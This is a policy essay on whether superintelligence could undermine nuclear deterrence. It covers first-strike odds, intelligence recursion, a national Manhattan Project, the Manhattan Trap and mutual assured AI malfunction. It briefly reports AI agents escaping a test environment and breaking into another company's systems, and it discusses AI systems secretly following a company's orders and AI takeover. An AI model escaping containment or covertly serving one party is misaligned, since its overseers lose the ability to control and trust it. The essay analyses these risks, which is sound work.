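An attacker that fails to destroy all of its rival's weapons might still escape retaliation by shooting down the missiles the rival launches in response. A missile from Russia or China would reach the United States in less than 30 minutes, travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. Existing American defences could probably stop a single missile, but Lalwani expects their success rate to fall dramatically against a large salvo. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's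 long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

AI might help interceptors distinguish warheads from decoys and predict their paths. But it would have to learn from data about the enemy's decoys, and the enemy can hide that data or falsify it during missile tests. The defender would also need years to build the system, which gives the enemy time to respond with more missiles, more decoys or other means of delivery. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop.

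### How many warheads have to survive?

Even a small chance that each warhead survives can make a first strike very dangerous. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a country has 300 warheads and that each has the same independent chance *s* of surviving the attack. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − s)³⁰⁰

| Chance that each warhead survives | Average number that survive | Chance that at least one survives |
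|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 30 | almost 100 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 3 | 95 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.3 | 26 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.03 | 3 per cent |

An attack that destroys each warhead with 99 per cent reliability would thus be almost certain to leave at least one intact. If a missile defence then stopped nine out of ten surviving warheads, the chance of at least one getting through would fall to 26 per cent. To be 99 per cent confident of stopping them all, the attacker would have to reduce each warhead's chance of getting past both the attack and the defence to about one in 30,000.

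All the warheads on a submarine survive or sink together. According to Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute discuss Chinese articles which claim that a new detection system could reduce the survivability of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. They doubt the claim, because the system would need several layers of connected sensors and probably a great deal of data on the submarines' signatures. Even if each submarine had only a 5 per cent chance of surviving, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten at sea escaped would be 40 per cent. Winter-Levy says that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

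The attacker's odds improve if it strikes without warning in peacetime. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* notes that most of a country's weapons are then in silos, ports and garrisons whose positions the attacker knows, and only a handful of submarines are hidden. With four at sea, the chance that one escapes falls to 19 per cent. However, the attacker may also have to disarm its victim's allies at the same time, which raises the number of targets again.

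The independence assumption also makes the calculation look more precise than it is. If the attacker's AI has misunderstood how the enemy hides its launchers, it may miss dozens of them for the same reason. The attacker cannot fully test for such an error without launching the attack. Lalwani asks whether a US president would believe a system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty, and would then risk the country by acting on it.

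How many surviving weapons would make a strike unsafe is partly a political question. According to Winter-Levy, most academic deterrence theorists think that destroying 90 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be almost pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. The US government has long followed a different approach, damage limitation, under which losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who thinks this way might attack without expecting to escape unharmed, particularly if waiting seemed likely to lead to a worse war. Such a strike would not be safe by any ordinary standard, but fear of it could still lead a rival to act first.

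### Could cheap engineering overcome these obstacles?

A more alarming argument is that the obstacles are expensive, but not impossible, to overcome. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead could then build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors faster than its rival could build countermeasures.

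Pimpale proposes a constellation of radar satellites to look for submarine wakes, and other satellites that use pulses of light to find even stationary submarines within about 200 metres of the surface. Radar can detect the wakes only in certain conditions and the light needs clear weather, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine once a satellite had found it. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down the missiles that survived. More accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads, which might reduce the death toll from millions to tens of thousands and weaken the moral objections to a strike.

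The argument depends on what Pimpale calls the cost-exchange ratio, meaning how much one side must spend to cancel out an additional weapon on the other. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. Cutting the interceptor's cost to $100,000 would shift the advantage to the defender, but that would be a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction that Pimpale forecasts would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

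The evidence for even a tenfold reduction in hardware costs is incomplete. Pimpale uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of aerospace spending goes to intellectual work. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI made all of this free, production costs would still be 31 to 51 per cent of the original total, so hardware would become two or three times cheaper. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70 to 80 per cent.

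Pimpale gives some reasons to think AI might make military equipment much cheaper. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because few buyers share the cost of designing and testing it. Military equipment also involves more paperwork and security checks than commercial equipment, which leaves more for AI to automate. Large savings are therefore plausible for some components, but these figures do not show that the savings would extend to a whole strike force.

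A rich attacker might not need such a favourable ratio. It could outspend a poorer rival, or use interceptors only against the few missiles that survived its first strike. But it could hardly launch thousands of satellites in secret. The defender would see them and could build more missiles, sabotage the AI project behind the satellites or prepare to launch as soon as its sensors detected an attack. Pimpale accepts that such reactions could raise the risk of war before the attacker finished building anything.

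### A lead in AI research

Hendrycks and colleagues see superintelligence more as a way to speed up all military innovation than as a particular weapon. They suggest that its sole owner might overwhelm rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The comparison shows how large the gap in power could be, but the Aztecs could not retaliate against Spain.

A small research lead could grow into a large one through intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors. Whether progress speeds up depends on how fast the research gets harder. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability takes *b* times as much research as the doubling before it, and that AI systems do all the research. If they can do twice as much of it after each doubling, the time needed for the next one changes by a factor of

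b / 2

Each doubling takes less time than the last when *b* is below 2, but progress slows when *b* is above 2, even though machines do all the work.

If the first doubling takes six months and *b* is 1.5, the next two take about 4.5 and 3.4 months. A rival that follows the same path three months later starts half a doubling behind. By the time the leader completes its eighth doubling, after nearly 22 months, the rival is almost three doublings behind, although its delay is still three months. If *b* is 2.5, the second and third doublings take 7.5 and 9.4 months, and a three-month delay leaves the rival behind by a shrinking fraction of a doubling.

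Real research would probably speed up less than this simple model suggests. AI systems need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves, and a company cannot double its chip supply whenever its software improves. The rival might also catch up by stealing the leader's work or copying its published results. For both reasons, it is harder to infer a permanent advantage from a brief period of rapid progress.

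The leader would then have to turn capability into military power. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress produces an advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage arrives first, those states are vulnerable for a time. Testing weapons, training forces and revising plans would still slow the attacker, especially when one mistake could bring nuclear retaliation.

Intelligence analysis could be an exception, because a state that suddenly became much better at interpreting the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects would not have to build anything a rival could see. This seems more dangerous for mobile launchers than for submarines, since satellites already monitor land, while searching the whole ocean would probably require many new sensors. A rapid research breakthrough is therefore more likely to expose part of a nuclear arsenal than all of it at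 once.

The reaction to Anthropic's Mythos models gives a rough indication of how large one company's lead was in 2026. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the US government that the models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press. They wanted the government to lift restrictions on the models, so they had a motive to play down the danger, but many of them said they regularly used other companies' models and open-source ones for security work. If they were right, Anthropic's lead in one of the most worrying capabilities was far too small to give it power over other developers, let alone states. This is weak evidence of how large a lead might become if AI took over the research.

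### Could a company do it?

A company that built superintelligence would start with weaker defences than a state. It has no nuclear deterrent, and its staff, offices and data centres are usually within reach of a government's police. It might still attack infrastructure with a cyberweapon. It might also gain power from inside the state if the armed forces and ministries came to depend on AI systems that secretly followed the company's instructions. The company could then take over the government using the state's own army, as long as the systems kept following its instructions and the officials who used them didn't notice.

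A government that restricts a domestic company destroys very little and risks no nuclear retaliation, so by the logic of Powell's model, even a modest shift in power can justify acting early.

In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its more limited version, Fable 5, which the company had just released widely. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models before release. Anthropic considered the restriction on its models unwarranted but disabled both for all its customers to comply.

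Anthropic also had some power in its relationship with the government. Reuters (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had responded by putting the company on a national security blacklist. Reuters also cites a *New York Times* report that the NSA lost access to Mythos during the dispute. A government that relies on a company's AI may therefore harm itself by cutting the company off.

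The case is reassuring about a company that obeys the law and sells its models openly, but less so about one that wants to seize power. As the Associated Press describes it, the order restricted who could use the two models but did not take them away or stop Anthropic from developing better ones. A company planning to strike would have little reason to release its best model, and officials might not learn how capable that model was until the company no longer had to obey them. The government's advantage depends on officials knowing what is happening inside the company while they can still intervene.

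A foreign government has fewer options. It cannot give orders to an American company, and it may not believe that the company would act independently of the US government, especially if the US took over the research as a national project. It would have to either trust the US government to control the company or try to stop the work on its own.

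## What would a national Manhattan Project for superintelligence gain and provoke?

If the US government took over the most advanced AI research, it would have less reason to fear a company turning superintelligence against it. Rival states would worry more, because the government that commands the American armed forces would then also control the strongest American AI. Supporters of a national project accept that risk because they think China might otherwise build superintelligence first. Critics reply that a race would give China a reason to attack and leave less time to make the technology safe.

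### From *Situational Awareness* to the Genesis Mission

The best-known argument for a national project is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work on controlling superintelligent AI at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and he thinks no startup could handle it. Kannegieter (2024), writing for the national security site Lawfare, objected that Aschenbrenner's belief that AGI is imminent rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

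Aschenbrenner's proposal stops short of outright nationalization. According to *AGI as National Security*, an unsigned set of notes on his essay, the AI companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts and work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed do. Congress would provide trillions of dollars. Democracies would form a coalition modelled on the Quebec Agreement, under which the United States and Britain cooperated on the atomic bomb, and there would eventually be a nonproliferation regime like the one for nuclear weapons.

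The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made a shorter proposal in November 2024. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) begins with a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted a "DX" rating for the project, which puts an order ahead of almost everything else a supplier must deliver. Neither measure deals with safety or the theft of models. The commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so its target was close to what others call superintelligence.

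A year later President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but the programme itself is very different. The Energy Department is to build a computing platform on which scientists can train AI models on federal data and automate their experiments. Trump gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to get the platform working on at least one of them. The department hopes to double the productivity and impact of American research, according to *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025).

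| | Goal | Who does the work | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Superintelligence before China | AI companies under government leadership | Trillions of dollars from Congress |
| The commission | AGI before China | AI, cloud and data-centre companies | Long-term contracts and priority for supplies |
| Genesis Mission | Faster scientific research | Energy Department laboratories and outside partners | Existing facilities and whatever Congress provides |

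The comparison between the Genesis Mission and the Manhattan Project has some basis. The Energy Department's national laboratories have their roots in the wartime project, and the mission has a military side, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) describes as work on the nuclear stockpile and "defense-ready" materials. But the Manhattan Project existed to build one weapon, and the army ran it in secret with more than 100,000 workers. Trump's order sets out a science programme. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence, depends on Congress for money and directs officials to look for opportunities to collaborate with other countries. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'*, connects the order to an earlier White House promise to create the world's best scientific datasets for AI.

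### The case for a national project

American restraint would not stop China from building superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* opposes racing but gives an example of why a government might race anyway. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that cares only about national survival and considers both outcomes equally disastrous will go ahead.

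A lead could also give a project more time for safety work. A project 12 months ahead can stop for most of a year at the most dangerous point and still finish first, whereas one level with its rival would fall behind if it stopped at all. Slowing everyone down might achieve less than it seems to, because safety researchers may need the most capable systems, both to study and to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this argument for racing in *Against racing to AGI* but reject its conclusion.

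A national project could help protect an American lead from theft. Aschenbrenner warned that within 12 to 24 months American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party, as Axios reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). The government could put the work at a few guarded sites, vet the staff and use the intelligence agencies to look for spies. It could also end the competition between American companies, which Aschenbrenner, in *The Project*, blames for overriding safety. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, having more teams can increase the danger, which offers some support for his view.

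Finally, supporters argue that if someone is going to have a decisive advantage, it should be a democracy, which is less likely to use it to entrench a dictatorship. They could point to American restraint when the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. They also expect superintelligence to cure diseases and speed up economic growth, so a delay would postpone those benefits.

These arguments are strongest if China would build superintelligence regardless of what the United States did, and much weaker if China would hold back as long as the United States also held back.

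### Where the project could end

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a national project to go badly. They imagine the government using emergency powers to send AI chips to a compound in the desert, which Chinese satellites could easily see and where many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They then draw a tree of possible outcomes:

- China sabotages the project, and the two countries escalate.
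- China leaves the project alone and overtakes it. If China then loses control of an intelligence recursion, everyone dies, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "omnicide". If it keeps control and builds a superweapon, it crushes the United States.
- China leaves the project alone and the United States stays ahead. If the United States loses control, everyone dies. If it keeps control and builds a superweapon, it crushes China. If it keeps control but gets no superweapon, the balance of power hardly changes, but Beijing treats the attempt as a severe escalation.

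Hendrycks and colleagues call extreme escalation the typical outcome. The tree has no probabilities, so whether escalation is typical depends on how likely one thinks each branch is. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has an 80 per cent chance of staying ahead if China does not sabotage the project, and that whichever country leads has an 80 per cent chance of keeping control. Suppose also that the United States has an even chance of getting a superweapon if it keeps control, while China is certain to get one if it keeps control. The table gives the results for two chances of sabotage.

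| Outcome | 50 per cent chance of sabotage | 10 per cent chance of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 66 per cent | 39 per cent |
| The United States crushes China | 16 per cent | 29 per cent |
| Everyone dies | 10 per cent | 18 per cent |
| China crushes the United States | 8 per cent | 14 per cent |

Protecting the project from sabotage makes an American victory more likely, but it raises the risk of extinction in the same proportion, because the project is more likely to get far enough that someone could lose control of the AI. Better security therefore helps a country only if it has also worked out how to control the AI it is building.

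A supporter of the project could fairly object that the tree leaves out the alternative. Even without the project, China might build superintelligence, or American companies might build it and lose control of it. The right comparison is between a tree with the project and one without it. "Escalation" also covers everything from an angry diplomatic note to a war, so we learn little about how bad the project would be from the fact that most branches end there.

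### The Manhattan trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a more careful argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant two assumptions behind the case for racing and try to show that racing is self-defeating if both are true. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which requires it to arrive suddenly and defeat nuclear deterrence. The other is that states understand this and act rationally to protect their survival.

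#### War

If China understands that an American superintelligence could disarm it, China has a strong reason to stop the project. It might try a limited attack with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, in the hope that Washington would not risk nuclear war over some data centres. Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States could avoid this danger, and each one undermines the case for racing:

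- China might not realize how important superintelligence is. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
- The United States might hide its progress. But a project this big would need enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers, and Soviet spies penetrated even the original Manhattan Project.
- China might hold back because it expects to win. But then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

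The last point is a problem for the claim that a lead provides time for safety work. A lead of a few weeks would not frighten China much, but it would also allow little safety work. A lead of a year or more would allow a real pause, but it would also give China a year to notice that it was losing and respond.

There is little evidence on how a rival would respond. In one war game about a race to superintelligence, players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, but they had nothing real to lose. Rendall and colleagues describe a less direct route to war, in which an AI race worsens existing tensions and makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate. Burdette and Demelash, by contrast, consider preventive war unlikely.

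Advocates of racing have a good reply, which is that a state can take a threat seriously enough to race without being sure enough to attack. China might think that an American project had a 20 per cent chance of producing a decisive advantage. That could justify spending heavily on its own project without justifying an attack on a nuclear power. Likewise, the United States might reasonably race against a threat that it considered too uncertain to go to war over. Racing therefore need not provoke an attack. However, the range of beliefs that justify racing but not attacking shrinks as the project gets closer to success, and it is much narrower for covert sabotage than for open attack.

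#### Loss of control

A country would gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved faster than rivals could respond. Katzke and Futerman argue that such rapid progress would also be the hardest to control, because methods that worked on one system might fail on a far more capable successor, and researchers would have little time to develop new ones. Losing control would be catastrophic, since an AI that could defeat the world's armies could also defeat the army of the country that built it.

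There isn't much evidence that a leading developer under competitive pressure would keep a promise to slow down when it reached the dangerous stage. OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling superintelligence and committed 20 per cent of its computing power to the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount that it disbanded the team in 2024, and that press reports indicated it had not kept the commitment. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. An opinion article in Common Dreams notes that OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test.

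Aschenbrenner could cite both episodes as support, because they show private companies failing at a job he wants to give to the government. But a government project racing against China would face the same pressure, and its secrecy would make mistakes harder for outsiders to catch.

#### Power at home

Whoever controlled a superintelligence that could overpower China could also use it to overpower Congress, the courts and the rest of the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman think that this would make a coup far more likely and that democracy might come to depend on the goodwill of a few officials. Preventing this would require an AI that refuses unconstitutional orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal ones. Nobody knows how to guarantee that, and a secret, rushed programme seems a bad place to work it out.

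Supporters of a race to superintelligence can answer that a company with the same system would be even less accountable than a government. This is a good argument for public control of superintelligence if it is coming anyway, but not for trying to get it sooner.

#### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Even if a race is bad for everyone, it may be unavoidable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, so both race although both would be happier if neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the racers' view in this way. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. The difference shows up in the values that the two papers assign to the possible outcomes:

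| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It alone holds back | 0 | 0 |

The important difference is in the first two rows. In the prisoner's dilemma a state would rather race alone than have both sides hold back, while in the trust dilemma it prefers that both hold back. The trust dilemma has the same structure as Schelling's problem of surprise attack, with racing in place of striking, so the same formula gives the point at which fear of the other side justifies racing. With the values in the table, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89 per cent likely to race. A state could therefore have considerable doubt about its rival and still hold back, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections would not have to be perfect.

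That conclusion depends on the numbers. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent. If it were worth more than 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would be enough by itself. The value of racing alone depends on the risks of war, loss of control and tyranny. In the earlier example, where the United States compared a 10 per cent risk with a 20 per cent risk, adding an 11 per cent chance of an equally disastrous war to the 10 per cent option would make the two options equally bad.

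Katzke and Futerman's argument also depends on what governments want, because it assumes that states seek security rather than supremacy. A leader who valued dominance for its own sake might prefer to race alone even at considerable risk. The argument is therefore strongest against the claim that the United States must race in self-defence. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

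### Would winning be worth the risk?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also start by accepting what racers believe: AGI is feasible soon, it gives its owner a decisive advantage, national security depends on who gets it, and others are racing or soon will be. They argue that racing would still be a mistake because it increases several catastrophic risks, meaning risks of at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. These include takeover by a misaligned AI, misuse of an obedient one, preventive war, a collapse caused by many smaller disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines.

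Because these risks rest on different assumptions, someone who doubts one still has to consider the others. Modest increases in several risks can also add up. To use invented figures, if racing raised each of the five from 3 to 5 per cent, and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would rise from 14 to 23 per cent.

How much racing adds to this total depends on whether China would race anyway. A misaligned Chinese AI would be as dangerous to Americans as a misaligned American one, so if China is certain to build AGI quickly, American restraint removes only part of the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they deny that China is such an opponent and point out that its decision depends partly on what the United States does. *Against Aschenbrenner* goes further and argues that describing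 AI as a struggle for national survival helps to create the race.

The first Manhattan Project shows how this premise can be wrong. Fear of a German bomb drove the American effort, yet Germany never came close to building one. The mistake was reasonable in wartime, when the United States could not ask Germany for inspections. Two governments at peace would have less excuse for it if they made no serious attempt to find out what the other was doing.

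Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. The difficulty of disarming a nuclear power supports their view. If they are right, a country would gain less from winning the race than racers think, and losing would be less dangerous. That weakens the case for a crash programme more than the case for ordinary competition, in which a country tries to have better AI than its rivals without expecting to control them.

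### Are the United States and China racing?

American leaders talk about AI as a race. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", and Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the AI industry to slow down. The next day a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should do so or face stricter rules. According to Common Dreams, Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins". He did not explain what winning meant. On 14 September he added that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president.

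The government's actions look less like a race for superintelligence. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared Aschenbrenner's forecasts with events up to May 2026. The AI companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used emergency production powers for such a project. It had also loosened its export controls, while a government trying to win above all else would be expected to tighten them, since slowing down competitors is half of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition of racing. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028 or later, so his prediction of a government project could still come true.

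The US government is therefore doing one part of what racers want, which is to avoid slowing American companies down. It has made exceptions, such as restricting foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The text of the Genesis Mission order doesn't support the Common Dreams article's reading of the mission as proof that Trump has adopted the Manhattan Project as his model.

Chinese official documents also mention leadership in AI, but they emphasize the economy. The State Council's 2017 AI development plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 and called for closer links between civilian and military research. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention both to developing "general artificial intelligence" and to guarding against its risks. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025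 is mostly about adoption, and aims for use of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. None of these goals is a plan to overpower other states. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba, for example, has said that it is working towards superintelligence.

Public evidence suggests that both governments want to lead in AI, but that neither has adopted the goal of a decisive advantage. This evidence is limited, because a government that wanted to disarm its rivals probably would not announce it, and a classified programme might leave few public traces.

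Washington's good intentions today may not reassure a rival much. American companies are trying to build superintelligence whether or not the government has a plan for it. If one of them came close, the government could take over the work, and a president who had never planned a Manhattan Project might then have a nearly finished one. China would have to decide how to respond before that happened.

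## How is mutual assured AI malfunction supposed to work?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any AI project that might give one state power over all the others. A government that expects such sabotage has less reason to start the project. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM in March 2025 as an alternative to a national race for superintelligence. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to disable a project rather than destroy a country.

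The idea of using force against dangerous AI projects predates MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI. He wrote that its members should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recounts. Yudkowsky wanted states to use force to uphold an agreement they had already signed, whereas MAIM's threat of force needs no treaty, though it might lead to one later.

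### The argument in five steps

1. A project that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it or loses control of it.
2. Both outcomes threaten rival states. A builder that keeps control could disarm them, and an AI that escapes control would endanger every country.
3. Rivals can disable the project more cheaply than the builder can protect it.
4. The builder can foresee this.
5. The builder therefore holds back, because it would be paying for a project that its rivals would not let it finish.

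Because of the first two steps, a rival does not need to predict whether the builder will keep control of its AI. The builder also cannot reassure its rivals just by making its AI safer, since better control makes the AI less likely to escape but the builder more likely to dominate. Because of the commitment problem, a promise of restraint would not help much either. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, gives the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

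The second step has a gap, because a state that kept control of superintelligence might still be unable to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. Rivals would have to act before they knew whether it could. Their doubts might keep them from firing missiles at a nuclear power, but would do little to stop them from spying on the project or disrupting it with a cyberattack. The argument is therefore much stronger for mild sabotage than for war.

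For the third step, Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a large data centre deep underground, out of reach of missiles, would take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. A build that normally takes 18 months would take between four and a half and seven and a half years. If the leading countries are only months apart in AI, the builder would lose its lead during such a delay. The underground site would also protect only against missiles. Insiders and hackers could still damage the project, and saboteurs could interfere with the construction.

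The estimate gives little information about the cost of defending against cyberattacks, which matters more if states prefer cyberattacks to missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. These are weaknesses of present-day AI development, and a government that took over the work could fix some of them, but only by spending time and money it would otherwise have spent on the race.

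### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues make a descriptive claim and a prescriptive one. The descriptive claim is that MAIM is already the default, because states have the motive and the means to sabotage a bid for dominance. The prescriptive claim is that states should preserve this situation and make it more stable. A person could accept either claim and reject the other. For example, someone might expect China to sabotage an American project and think this a terrible prospect because it could end in nuclear war.

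The paper's descriptive claim is best understood as a forecast, although the word "default" suggests that governments already behave this way. Discussing the paper on the Lawfare podcast that March, Hendrycks says he is describing where the world may be later, not how China currently thinks (*Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He expects governments to reach the same conclusion once more of their leaders believe that AI will soon be very powerful. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which surveys several possible futures for AI, is more tentative. It treats a world of mutual sabotage threats as a possible default, and as stable only if each side can see and sabotage what the other is doing.

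Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* makes the best attempt to put a number on the forecast, using the case of an American project and a Chinese saboteur. It gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, there is a 60 per cent chance that it will carry out enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it does, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that all of this happens. These are one analyst's judgements, and the chance of a standoff that lasts for years should be lower, since the estimate includes sabotage that delays American AI by only six months.

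The recommendation does not depend on that number alone. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks, and the threat works best if nobody has to carry it out. Delaney shows that whether such threats make the world better depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much the extra time would improve the chance of controlling superintelligence, and how much better it would be for the United States and China to share the future than for one of them to dominate it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is almost impossible to control without a long pause might accept a considerable risk of war to get one, but someone who thinks the control problem is nearly solved would not.

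### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder ranks hostile acts from mildest to most severe. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one with five rungs, and each step up from the first crosses a recognizable threshold.

| Rung | What the rival does | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learns what the project is doing and how far it has got | States already do this |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly slows the project or spoils its results | From watching to interfering |
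| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupts a data centre or the services it needs | From deniable to open action |
| Physical attack | Damages or destroys a data centre | From computer code to military force |
| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI | From the project to the country |

The lower rungs of the ladder have precedents, such as the covert sabotage carried out with the Stuxnet worm. A state that can stop a project near the bottom of the ladder has no reason to escalate further, and Hendrycks said on the podcast that physical strikes would be "pretty needless". Delaney extends the ladder to nuclear attacks on AI infrastructure but thinks each step up is much less likely than the one before.

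Escalating slowly gives both sides time to negotiate and shows the builder how seriously its rival takes the matter. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if all other communication fails, the rival can use an early act of sabotage to signal that the builder has crossed a line. Covert sabotage is a weak signal because the builder may mistake it for an engineering fault, lose some time and then carry on. An open cyberattack is a clear signal, but it puts the builder's government under pressure to respond.

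The ladder can deter a builder only if the builder has some idea of what would make its rivals start climbing. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of an intelligence recursion as the trigger. On the podcast, Hendrycks gave an example of why this would alarm other states. A company with about 200 researchers might replace them with 100,000 AI copies, each working 100 times as fast as a person. In theory that is 50,000 times as much research, although a shortage of chips for experiments would reduce the gain. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think the threshold has to be exact, but they accept that a builder would not know what to avoid if the threshold were a vague term such as "AGI". Critics doubt that recursion is a clear enough threshold.

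### How states could keep the threat stable

Nuclear deterrence needed deliberate upkeep. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each would remain exposed to the other's retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar upkeep for MAIM, and most of the measures they propose are meant to prevent unnecessary sabotage or unintended escalation.

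The first measure is to clarify the escalation ladder, so that each side knows in advance how the other is likely to respond to a dangerous project. Each would then be less likely to mistake a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. States would also need ways to disable a project without using missiles, because a state that has only missiles must either do nothing or start near the top of the ladder. Hendrycks therefore recommends that the United States improve its espionage and cyber capabilities.

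Another way to limit escalation is to build large data centres in remote places. This follows the nuclear planning principle of city avoidance, under which each side aimed its weapons at military bases instead of the other's cities. If a rival cuts power to a remote data centre, no city loses electricity, and if a rival bombs it, fewer people die. The victim's government is then under less pressure to retaliate.

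States would also have to distinguish projects that could upset the balance of power from ordinary data centres that run services such as chatbots, which may look much the same from the outside. A frightened state that couldn't tell them apart might attack both, or attack an ordinary data centre because it was easier to reach. Inspections would reduce this danger, and the threat of sabotage would give the builder a reason to allow them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly unarmed aircraft over their territory to show that they were not secretly preparing for war.

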